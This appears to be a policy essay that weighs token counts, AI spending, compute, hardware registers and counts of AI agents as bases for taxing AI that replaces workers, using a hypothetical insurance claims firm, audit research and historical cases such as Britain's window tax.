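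Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the tokens eight models used on 500 software problems, each attempted four times. Input tokens, many of them reread, made up most of the cost. Token use only weakly matched experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Almost 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, so a high count can be a sign that the work didn't get done. Newer models may waste less, and claims are more alike than software problems, so the match could be better at the claims firm.

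Even on the same problem, the most expensive attempt used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. This variation matters less for a firm's annual total, because chance differences mostly cancel out. If the standard deviation of tokens per claim were as large as the average, the total for 2 million independent claims would typically vary by 0.07%.

Changes that affect every claim don't cancel out. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that replacing a full specification of a coding task with a plain description raised token spending by 29.7%. If the same increase applied to claims agents, a single rewrite of the firm's instructions could raise its annual total from 40 billion tokens to almost 52 billion.

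Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers can often choose the level of effort. On its "high" setting, Muse Wonder cost $4.56 per task and scored three points lower than on "max", which cost $6.95. Irwin and colleagues add that an auditor who sees only the answers can't count hidden reasoning tokens. The firm might also have a second agent check the first one's work. If the checker read each finished 6,000-token file once, the token total would rise by 30% and the firm would settle no more claims, though it might make fewer mistakes.

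The number of tokens used also depends on the model. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared four models with roughly equal scores and found that they used between 94 million and 141 million output tokens on the same set of tests. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

Tokens are even harder to compare across different kinds of work. In Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, estimates that a single agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. The claims firm uses about 770 million a week to replace 188 clerks. The same article describes an OpenAI engineer who used 210 billion tokens in one week, more than the claims firm would use in five years.

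### Why the bill changes

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ widely. Friedman estimates that the price per token falls roughly 200-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

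Much of the disagreement about how fast AI prices are falling comes from what the studies compare. Many of those with the fastest falls follow the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices from across the market and adjusted them for the models' capability. That adjustment is uncertain, and other reasonable methods give falls of between 29% and 59% a year. The price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Almost all of the decline came from better models that arrived at similar prices, and Zhu's main index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. The data also didn't show that completing a task had become cheaper, partly because the token counts per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

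The claims firm's bill next year would depend partly on whether it chose to change models. If it kept its current model and the price fell by 7%, the bill would be $558,000. If it moved to a newer model of the same quality at 40% less per token, and used as many tokens, the bill would be $360,000. Two firms doing identical work could therefore report very different spending because one had changed models.

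Officials could correct for falling prices with an index, as statisticians do for inflation. This would help with industry totals, but officials could learn little from an average about what one firm paid. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that input prices have ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. At those prices, reading 40 billion tokens could cost anywhere from $400 to $6 million, although the cheapest model probably couldn't settle many claims.

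A firm may pay less than the posted price. Providers give discounts for text that a model has recently read, for work that can wait, and for commitments to spend a certain amount. Zhu notes that companies mostly keep their negotiated prices private, so outsiders can't tell whether discounts are growing. A firm that pays a fixed monthly subscription can double its use without changing its bill, as long as it stays within its allowance. If the AI comes as part of an office software package, the firm may have no separate AI spending to report.

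Token counts and spending are unreliable measures of work in different ways, so officials would learn more from having both. If the claims firm's bill fell to $12,000 and it still used 40 billion tokens, its average price must have dropped from $15 to 30 cents per million tokens. If tokens had fallen in proportion to spending, the firm might have lost customers or found a model that needed fewer tokens, and the official would have to ask which.

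### More activity than output

Even when AI use reflects extra activity, the firm may not produce much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers from the same period might have been using AI privately. Developers who used every type of tool recorded 180% more code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

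The figures for code changes and releases cover slightly different sets of tools. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. But the gap is just as clear for a single type of tool, as agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code. App stores also received more new apps, but use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

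The claims firm has fewer of these human steps because its software handles most claims from start to finish. Its token use may therefore track its output more closely than a software company's does. But if its 12 employees had to approve every payment, the agents could prepare far more claims than the firm settled.

Some employees use tokens just to raise the count. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some workers responded by having agents do unnecessary tasks. Amazon said the numbers didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that the top user on a similar leaderboard at Meta, since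 taken down, averaged 281 billion tokens.

The fashion for running up token counts faded once companies saw the bills. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported in July that companies were seeing costs rise without a similar rise in productivity, and were looking for tools that send easy questions to cheaper models. By the end of October, Amazon was telling staff to stop padding their AI use, according to WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026). An official who treated token counts as a measure of work would have seen a boom in the spring and perhaps a slump in the autumn, though part of each would have come from changes in how managers rewarded people. A tax on tokens would instead give firms a reason to make the count look small.

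### Tokens or operations?

Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier measure of displaced work than the number of operations a chip performs. In their example, a provider halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, but those tokens still replace as much human work as before.

It helps to split the count for a claim into two parts:

operations per claim = tokens per claim × operations per token

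A more efficient way of running the same model reduces operations per token without changing the token count. Irwin and colleagues are right about that case. A similar problem affects measures of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An official who tracked only raw computing capacity would have badly underestimated how much agent work the chips could do. But both figures measure capacity, not the operations the chips performed.

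The argument is weaker when a firm changes models, because the number of tokens per claim can change. A small model may need few operations per token but reason at much greater length. Suppose the claims firm switched to a model that needed a fifth of the operations per token and five times as many tokens. Its total operations would stay the same, but its token count would rise from 40 billion to 200 billion. Irwin and colleagues' example rules this out by keeping the number of tokens fixed. The National Law Review similarly objects that the amount due under a token tax would depend heavily on which models a business used and less on the value or complexity of the work.

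Tokens still seem the better choice for records about individual firms, mainly because the claims firm's bill already lists its tokens, while the firm has no way of knowing how many operations the provider used.

### What officials could still learn

Token counts and AI spending are most useful for comparing a firm with itself over a short period. If the claims firm's AI bill rose from $1,000 to $50,000 a month in the same quarter its headcount fell from 200 to 12, an official would have good reason to think software had taken over the work. A firm that had sent the work to 188 contractors abroad would show the same fall in headcount without the rise in AI spending.

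The figures can also give a rough estimate of how much human work AI replaced, but only if officials know which model the firm uses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as people on the longest tasks the models can complete half the time. Dividing the claims firm's $600,000 in AI spending by 3% suggests that it replaced $20 million of human work. It actually replaced $11.28 million in wages, so the estimate is within a factor of two. With the cheaper model, the firm would spend $12,000, and the same calculation would suggest that it replaced only $400,000 of work, or fewer than seven clerks.

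AI spending per employee is more informative than the total. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Bain consultant Jue Wang gave an example of companies spending $200 a month on tokens for each developer. If the claims firm had kept its 200 clerks and spent that much on AI tools for each, it would have paid $480,000 a year, not far below its bill after automation. But that is $2,400 per employee, compared with $50,000 after automation, when only 12 are left.

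High spending per employee doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said something is wrong if an engineer who costs $500,000 isn't using $250,000 of tokens. A company that followed this advice would spend five times as much per employee as the claims firm without necessarily having cut a job. An official could reasonably respond to a high figure by asking what the AI does. A low figure is weak evidence that AI hasn't replaced anyone, because with the cheaper model the claims firm spends only $1,000 per employee, less than half of what Wang's developers use.

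## Avoiding a token or compute tax

A firm's recorded AI spending can be low because its model is cheap or because someone has underreported its use. Providers have the most to gain from underreporting. At the House bill's 3% rate, a provider with $10 billion in AI revenue would save $30 million by hiding a tenth of it. The claims firm has much less to gain, but it might still disappear from the figures if it switched to a cheaper way of running its agents that no provider bills for.

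### Hiding or relabelling a sale

The simplest way for a provider to avoid the tax is to report fewer tokens than it billed for. If it sold 10 trillion tokens and reported 9 trillion, its return would look normal, and officials would need another record, such as its customers' invoices, to find the gap. Casar's first proposal, which also measured computing power, would give officials a clue, because the provider would seem to need 11% more operations per token than it really did. But this wouldn't prove underreporting, since a switch to a larger model could produce the same increase.

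A provider can also lie about which model it runs. Irwin and colleagues mention providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer pays for. This mostly cheats the customer. The two Meta models cost $6.95 and $0.14 per test task, so a provider that billed for the expensive one and ran the cheap one would overcharge by $6.81 a task and still owe the full 21 cents of tax on the bill. If each family of models had its own tax rate, as Irwin and colleagues propose, the provider would have a reason to tell the tax office that it ran a low-rate model, even though its invoice listed a different one.

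A vendor can lower the tax without lying outright by bundling AI with other products. Suppose a vendor sells the claims firm an office package and a claims agent together for $700,000, and the agent alone would cost $600,000. If the vendor attributes only $100,000 of the price to AI, a 3% tax falls from $18,000 to $3,000. Officials could compare that $100,000 with the agent's standalone price, but only if the vendor also sells the agent on its own. Chicago largely avoids the problem by taxing cloud software and AI models at the same rate, so a vendor gains nothing by relabelling one as the other.

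Companies in the same group can set almost any price for what they sell each other. If an insurer's subsidiary ran the claims agents and charged its parent $1 per million tokens instead of $15, the charge for 40 billion tokens would fall from $600,000 to $40,000, and a 3% tax on it would fall from $18,000 to $1,200. The House bill's token calculation partly addresses this because it uses market value. The tax would be 2% of $600,000, or $12,000, so the low internal price wouldn't help much. Officials would look for internal prices well below what outsiders pay, but market prices vary so widely that a group could defend many different figures.

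### Moving the computers

Faivre and Cen, like ITIF, warn that AI companies may respond to a tax on data centres' electricity by moving computing abroad. Lautz and colleagues make a similar point about proposals to end fast deductions for data centres, which Leddy reports don't apply to investment outside the United States. Such a move would show up as continued growth in American customers' spending on AI while domestic data centres used less power than expected.

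Irwin and colleagues' tax is based on the customer's bill, so companies might avoid it by moving the bill abroad instead of the servers. An insurance group could have a foreign subsidiary buy the inference and use it on American claims. The American company would then pay the subsidiary for "claims services", which would appear in its accounts as an ordinary payment to an affiliate. A foreign provider without an American office might also never register for the tax. Chicago requires customers to file a return if the provider doesn't collect the tax, which helps in that case because the customer is within the city's jurisdiction.

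A large company could also build its own data centre and run its agents there, leaving no sale to tax. The building and its grid connection would be hard to hide, and the Senate committee staff's plan to estimate receipts would cover the very largest operators. But officials would still have to decide which work inside counted as AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind search results counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model.

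### Three stages of audit

In Irwin and colleagues' three-stage audit, the cloud company would begin with the least intrusive check and go further only if that failed.

The first check, the outside count, compares the cloud company's log with the provider's total. This is difficult because reasoning can be hidden and a provider can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways.

If the outside count failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on the average number of tokens that its type of model uses in a run. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from oil-rich states such as Norway, and want an independent commission to keep the averages up to date. Officials would charge the standard amount when a reported count looked too low. They would need to know only which model the provider ran and how often, though a provider that substitutes models would hide the model. A provider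 with unusually heavy use could still report the average without raising suspicion. If a typical run took 4,000 tokens and its own took 12,000, it could leave out two thirds of its tokens.

Standard rates also replace a record with an estimate, so the government might collect roughly the right amount overall without knowing whether the claims firm had doubled its use of AI.

As a last resort, the provider would have to show outside auditors how the model generated its answers so the auditors could confirm the token count. AI companies would probably object that this exposed their trade secrets.

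Irwin and colleagues say that outside counts and standard rates are both unsolved problems, so the only audit stage that would currently work is the last resort, full access to the model. They still rate the token tax as highly auditable in their comparison with other robot taxes. That seems too generous for a tax that a government might want to introduce soon.

### What the audit research has measured

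Researchers have been developing ways to audit token counts since 2025, mainly to protect customers from overcharging. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could report four, and the customer would see the same word. In tests on a small open-weight model, they found that a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% while reporting only token sequences that the model could plausibly have produced. That figure came from a setting that let the model choose fairly unlikely tokens, and it fell to 1.8% or 0.28% with stricter settings.

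They also prove that when a text's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, only charging by the character removes providers' incentive to misreport. A government could tax characters for the same reason, since buyers and sellers can both count them, although buyers can't count the characters in reasoning they don't see.

In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) propose a statistical test. An auditor sends the provider a series of questions and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens each answer should have taken. Let *E* be the reported count minus this estimate. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

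new score = old score × (1 + λ*E*)

Here λ is a small weight, 0.07 for one of the tested models. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. If the provider adds tokens, the score grows, and the auditor flags the provider once the score passes 20. That threshold keeps the risk of a false accusation at 5% or less. Ignoring random variation, the score would pass 20 after 45 answers if the provider added one token to each, and after 16 if it added three. In the experiments, the test caught simulated dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one.

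The test requires access to the model's probabilities, so it belongs to the full-access stage. It is also designed to detect overreported tokens, whereas a provider that wants to pay less tax reports too few, which makes *E* negative and shrinks the score. An auditor could probably reverse the test to detect low counts, but the provider could also leave out whole conversations, which no test of the reported ones would find.

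Hidden reasoning has the same problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. In their audit, the provider commits to a coded fingerprint of every hidden token. The auditor then checks a random sample against that commitment and tests whether the sampled reasoning is relevant to the answer. This caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. The relevance check looks for padding, so it would be little help against a provider that left real reasoning out.

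In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three audits of this kind and found that a dishonest provider could pass them with false counts, because the audits rely on evidence from the provider itself. Wage reports avoid this weakness because the worker has separate evidence of what the employer paid.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to that arrangement. The provider signs a receipt when it accepts a call from an agent, and other signed records show who sent the call and why. If someone submits those records separately from the bill, a call that the provider left off the bill appears as a record without a charge. The extra processing took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, which a claims firm would hardly notice. Du and colleagues designed the system to check bills, but a tax office that received the same records could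 use them to check a provider's return.

### When there is no provider

When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the state has no provider to audit and must rely on the firm's own logs to count the tokens it uses.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading proprietary ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December. This gap might matter to a research lab, but it matters less for work like settling routine claims, which doesn't get harder each year. Once a leading model can do such work, an open-weight model will probably be able to do it soon afterwards.

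The claims firm wouldn't need much hardware. Its 40 billion tokens a year average about 1,270 a second, rising to perhaps 5,000 at busy times. Speeds depend heavily on the model, but suppose a server with eight AI chips handles 3,000 tokens a second, costs $400,000, lasts four years and draws 10 kilowatts. The firm would need two, which would cost $200,000 a year, plus about $14,000 for electricity at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. An engineer would add $150,000, bringing the annual total to $364,000, compared with the $600,000 the firm pays its provider now.

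On these assumptions, the firm would save $236,000 a year by leaving its provider, about 13 times what it would save in tax. A 3% tax would therefore have little effect on the decision, and the government could lose sight of the firm's AI use even if no one was trying to avoid tax. But if the firm could do the same work with a model that cost $12,000 a year to rent, it would have no financial reason to buy servers.

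### The House bill's test for open-weight models

The House bill would tax a company that deploys an open-weight model only if it used the model "to reduce workforce costs", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. To apply the rule, officials would have to find out that the company runs such a model, determine why, and value the tokens.

None of the firm's routine filings would show that it runs a model. Its tax return would include a deduction for $800,000 of computer equipment, but plenty of firms buy servers for other reasons.

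The purpose is easier to judge for a firm that has shrunk. The claims firm's payroll fell from $12 million to $720,000 while it settled as many claims as before. The Treasury could presume in its detailed rules that a firm had used its model to reduce workforce costs if payroll fell by more than half and sales held steady, unless the firm proved otherwise. But the competitor that opened with 12 people never had a larger payroll to reduce. A firm that took on twice as many claims without hiring anyone would also have avoided workforce costs without reducing them, and it could argue that the rule didn't apply.

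Officials could value the tokens if cloud companies sold access to the same open-weight model. At $1 per million, the claims firm's 40 billion tokens would be worth $40,000, and a 2% tax would come to $800. The count would still come from the firm's own logs. An inspector could work out that the two servers can process at most about 189 billion tokens a year, but not how many they actually processed.

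Officials can therefore check the condition reasonably well only for a firm that has cut its payroll and that they already know is running a model. According to PolicyRisk, the bill also taxes companies that modify certain foundation models, so a firm that adapted an open-weight model to its own claims might owe the tax whatever its purpose. A simpler rule would require every business above a certain revenue to report the models it runs, but not its reasons for running them. More firms would have to file, including some that use AI only for research, but none would have to admit that it was replacing staff.

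### Finding the hardware

Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking the chips that run self-hosted models. They cite a proposal for an international register of advanced AI chips, which would show who could train and run the most capable models. Sellers could report their buyers, so officials wouldn't have to rely on owners for the information. But a register designed to find large AI developers might leave out the claims firm, which has only 16 chips. A register that covered every advanced chip would also have to track resales. Even then, officials would know that the firm owned 16 chips, but not whether it was using them to settle claims or produce video, or had switched them off.

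Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports. Data centre operators need to know who their large customers are to tell whether the rule applies. A reporting duty for cloud companies could build on the same customer checks, although the rule is unrelated to tax and wouldn't affect an American firm with two servers of its own.

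Hardware attestation would show more than ownership. A secure part of the processor would sign a statement about what the processor had run, so officials wouldn't have to trust logs that the firm could edit. Irwin and colleagues leave open whether this can verify how a chip is used, how much it would slow the work down, and how to keep a firm's data confidential. Attestation would also be more intrusive than payroll reporting, since the claims firm's wage statements to the state listed its clerks and their pay but not the work they did.

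Taxes on equipment are less intrusive. Ramzanali lists a computer equipment tax, paid mainly by data centre operators, among the options. If the tax also covered ordinary businesses, a 3% rate would raise $24,000 when the claims firm bought its servers, and the seller's records would confirm the purchase. Officials would then get no new information from the tax until the firm replaced the servers, perhaps four years later. An electricity tax would be even less useful here. The two servers draw 20 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the one-megawatt threshold in Salinas's bill, and with 188 fewer people, the office might use less electricity overall than before.

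Customer reports from cloud companies look like the best value. A cloud company already knows what each business pays for AI models and rented chips, and could send the tax office a yearly list. The list would include firms that run open-weight models on rented chips, although it wouldn't show what they used the chips for. It would leave out firms that own their servers, so chip sellers would have to report their buyers too. Officials would still miss second-hand chips, purchases through foreign affiliates, and small models that run on ordinary office computers. A firm missed in any of these ways could probably also keep its agents off an official register.

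## Counting AI agents as workers

A government that can't see a firm's chips or tokens could ask it how many AI agents it has. American employers already answer a similar question about people on line 1 of the quarterly payroll return, and the answer is useful because people are fairly standard units of labor. A clerk has one body and works about 2,000 hours a year, so the claims firm's 200 clerks could put in about 400,000 hours, or 12 minutes for each of its 2 million claims. If the firm had reported 20 million claims with the same staff, an official could have worked out that each claim got 72 seconds and asked how the clerks handled them so quickly.

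People are also expensive to add and remove. A firm has to advertise a job, train whoever takes it, pay them every payday, and give notice before a large round of dismissals. It wouldn't hire 50 clerks for a day just to improve a statistic, so its headcount usually changes only when its work changes or it finds another way to do the work. None of these limits apply to an AI agent. A firm can copy one for almost nothing and run the copy for ten seconds or ten years without paying it a wage.

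### Where one agent stops

On an average day, the claims firm settles about 5,500 claims. It rents one model under one software licence. Its managers have given the software three roles: checking that a claim is complete, assessing the damage and ordering the payment. At the busiest moment, about 30 copies are running, and any of them may start a temporary helper, called a sub-agent, to look up the price of a car door. Each claim is a separate conversation with the model. If an official asked how many agents the firm had that day, it could honestly answer 1, 3, 30 or 5,500, or a higher number if it included the helpers.

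Bloomberg Government reported Holtz-Eakin's worry that officials can't identify one token. That worry applies even more to agents, because a provider at least has to settle on a number of tokens to bill customers.

A programming experiment at Anthropic shows that the same AI workforce can honestly be counted in very different ways. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, all using the model Opus 4.6, spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Whenever an agent finished a task, a new session started with no memory of the last one except the notes in the project's files. There were nearly 2,000 sessions in all. The same work, which cost just under $20,000, could therefore be attributed to one model, 16 agents or nearly 2,000 sessions.

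Running more agents also didn't always get more work done. When 16 agents tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. According to Carlini, having 16 of them made no difference until he changed the tests so that they could work on different files.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a much larger team of agents that searched DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They too shared a single model, and some supervised others, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*.

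If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they worked 19,950 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But Hindustan Times reports that the company said an expert would have needed weeks or even months. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* reports that the agents used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 221,000 each, whereas Carlini's 16 agents used about 134 million each. Unless the two totals count tokens differently, one agent in the compiler project used about as many tokens as 600 agents in the DNA search, even though both projects took place at the same company in the same year.

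The timing of the count also matters. A team that exists for 21 hours would appear in a count like the one on Form 941 only if it worked during the pay period the count covers, and on most dates the correct count would have been zero.

### How companies count their agents

The bank BNY publishes one of the more careful counts. It had over 100 "digital employees" in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). By February 2026 it had 134, alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* puts the number at nearly 140. Each digital employee has a login, an employee number in the company directory and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

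These digital employees also resemble human ones in that BNY can't create them casually. Microsoft describes sixteen steps of review between an idea and a working agent, so the increase from over 100 to nearly 140 digital employees probably reflects real growth in what the bank has automated. But each one is a "super agent" that combines several agents, so a count of individual agents would be higher.

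BNY's count also doesn't show how much work each digital employee does. One checks addresses on international payments, for example to work out which country's York a supplier is in. Payment checks that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. If it handled 2,000 a day, it would do at least 167 hours of human work, about a day's work for 21 people. BNY counts it as one digital employee, the same as it would count one that handles ten requests a day.

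The consulting firm McKinsey reports far more agents than BNY, with fewer people. Its head, Bob Sternfels, said on a podcast that it had 20,000 agents and 40,000 human staff. At a trade show in January 2026 he put the number of agents nearer 25,000, and the firm later confirmed the higher figure, according to International Business Times UK's *The 50/50 Future*. That is five agents for every eight people, while BNY has one for every 359. McKinsey is much more likely to be counting smaller things as agents than to be over 200 times as automated as BNY.

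Companies can now buy software to keep a list of their AI agents. Workday, which sells personnel and finance systems, announced its Agent System of Record in February 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Workday unveils AI agent workforce management system* (2025) describes a roster of available agents, with controls to set what each agent may access and to switch it on or off. Techzine's *Workday tracks AI agent 'digital labour' in core systems of record* reports that the system covers other vendors' agents as well as Workday's own. Workday wants customers to manage employees, temporary workers and agents on the same platform.

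A roster like this is the closest thing to a staff list that a firm could show an inspector. But its contents depend on how the firm has set up its software. Workday's employees and customers talk to a single assistant that calls on other agents, so the roster lists several agents even though users interact directly with only one.

Lattice, another personnel software company, went further. On 9 July 2024 its chief executive announced in Franklin (2024), *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*, that it would be the first to give "digital workers" official employee records, with goals, performance measures and a manager. Three days later she added an update saying that Lattice would not pursue digital workers in the product because the idea had raised questions that had no answers yet. Adding software to an employee database is technically easy, but it is harder to say what the entry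 means. Lattice's post listed hiring, training and measurement among the things nobody had worked out.

All of these companies were counting for managers, customers or investors. None of them owed tax on the result.

### A levy of $1,000 per agent

Suppose the government charges every firm $1,000 a year for each agent it used that year. The claims firm could organise the same software in three ways:

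| How the firm describes its software | Agents | Levy | Levy per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claims service | 1 | $1,000 | 0.05 cents |
| One named digital worker for each clerk it replaced | 188 | $188,000 | 9.4 cents |
| Short-lived agents that settle 200 claims each and shut down | 10,000 | $10 million | $5 |

The model, the claims and the $600,000 inference bill are the same in every row. With 10,000 agents, the firm would owe almost 17 times as much in tax as it pays for the AI, so it would reorganise before the first tax bill arrived. Combining 188 digital workers into one service would save $187,000 a year and might take an engineer a few days. Within a year or two, nearly every firm would probably report one agent, and officials would have learned only that firms reorganise to lower their tax.

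The levy could also worsen the records firms already keep. A firm with 188 digital workers may keep a separate log for each and let each one see only certain files. If one starts paying fraudulent claims, the firm can find it and switch it off. The levy would encourage the firm to merge them into one service with access to everything, which would make bad payments harder for the firm and any inspector to trace.

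A subsidy would instead encourage firms to report more agents. If the government paid $1,000 towards each agent to encourage automation, the firm would report 10,000, or 2 million if it started a new one for each claim. Inventing employees is difficult because each needs a real Social Security number.

Lawmakers could try to settle how to count agents by defining "agent" in law. If they counted all copies of the same program as one agent, the 188 digital workers would become one. If they counted every running copy, they would have to decide whether a copy that restarts after a crash is a new agent.

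### Windows and the fiftieth employee

From 1696 to 1851, Britain taxed houses by their windows. Parliament wanted a rough measure of wealth, and assessors could count windows from the street, whereas the earlier tax on hearths had required them to go inside. People still argued about what counted as a window. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, mention a Cambridge professor who paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar in 1848. In 1850, people were still asking the government for a clearer definition.

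The number of windows in a house was a poor measure of wealth. Adam Smith pointed out that a house in a country town with a rent of £10 might have more windows than a London house with a rent of £500. Comparing McKinsey and BNY by their number of AI agents has the same flaw.

Under the rates that Parliament set in 1747, a house with nine windows paid nothing for them, but a house with ten paid sixpence on every window. The tenth window therefore cost five shillings a year. Higher rates began at 15 and 20 windows. Oates and Schwab collected tax records for 496 homes from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow, and found that owners had stopped just short of each step:

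| Windows | Share of homes just below the step | Share of homes at the step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 14 and 15 | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 19 and 20 | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament began taxing houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 homes from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven, compared with 3.0% in an earlier sample. The samples come from different counties, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a local preference for seven windows in Wiltshire and Hampshire is unlikely to explain the difference.

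Some people avoided the window tax by living with less light. Others boarded up windows until the tax collector had left, so the 1747 law set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice. Both groups gave up some light, at least for a while. A firm that merges its agents loses some convenience, but its claims still get settled, so a levy on agents would probably produce even more clustering than the window tax did.

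France has a similar threshold for employees. Many labour laws start to apply at 50, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Many more firms report 49 employees than 50, which suggests that firms stop hiring to stay below the threshold. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimated that these rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

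Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, offer a different explanation for the spike at 49. Many firms that declared 49 employees evidently had more. The spike appears in the headcount that employers declare on their tax returns, but it disappeared when the researchers rebuilt each firm's headcount from its employees' payroll records, using the same definition. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll records showed jumped from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold.

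Sloppy counting can't easily explain a jump at exactly the size where a low figure becomes useful. A wrong headcount on the tax return carried no tax penalty, whereas errors in the payroll records could lead to heavy fines. The false figures also seem to have helped firms avoid works councils, since the share of firms that had one or were trying to elect one rose from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49. Askenazy and colleagues think this partly undermines estimates of what the rules cost, which assume that firms obey them.

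France therefore had two headcounts for the same firms, one from tax returns and one from payroll records that named each worker. Only the tax return figure, which had no names attached, was easy to manipulate. A declared number of agents would be like that figure, but with no payroll records to check it against. If a rule applied to firms with 50 agents or more, some firms would merge their agents and others would just report 49, and researchers would have no individual records from which to work out the real number.

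### Other things to count

A government could count something other than agents. For the claims firm, four alternatives might look like this, if its software can log in to the systems of 20 insurers and order payments from one bank account:

| What the firm reports | Figure | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent hours | 376,000 a year | Nobody, once the old payroll is out of date |
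| Tasks completed | 2 million claims a year | The insurers |
| Most copies running at once | About 30 | The provider, in part |
| Permissions held | 21 | The insurers and the bank |

Human-equivalent hours are the hours that people would have needed to do the same work. The figure in the table is 188 clerks at 2,000 hours each. The measure resembles the full-time equivalents that French officials use, except that those are based on hours that people worked and were paid for. Human-equivalent hours would be as hard to check as Oberson's imputed wages, because in ten years BNY may have nobody who has checked a payment address by hand.

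Completed tasks are easier to check if a customer pays for each one. The insurers know how many claims they sent and which ones came back settled, and splitting the software into more agents doesn't change that number. But the task has to be something the customer would recognise. *The Agentic Work Unit*, by the software company Salesforce, defines the unit in its title as one discrete task that an agent accomplishes, such as processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or using a tool. An agent that settled a claim with five prompts and four uses of a tool might have done nine units of work, or just one.

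Salesforce reported 771 million of these units in a single quarter, up 57% from the quarter before. Some of that growth may come from agents doing more work for customers, and some from agents taking more steps to do the same work. *AWU by Salesforce* (2026), an article in the trade publication CIO, calls the unit a "shiny new metric that tells CIOs little of value". It would be even less useful to officials, who, unlike customers, can't see what work was done.

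The number of copies running at once is the closest equivalent of people at their desks. Its average follows from a simple formula:

average number running = claims per hour × hours per claim

The claims firm settles about 228 claims an hour around the clock. If the software spends two minutes on each, an average of 7.6 copies run at once. An annual levy of $1,000 per copy, charged only for the time each copy ran, would come to about $7,600, whether the firm used 188 agents or 10,000. That solves the splitting problem, but the levy would halve if the firm switched to a model twice as fast.

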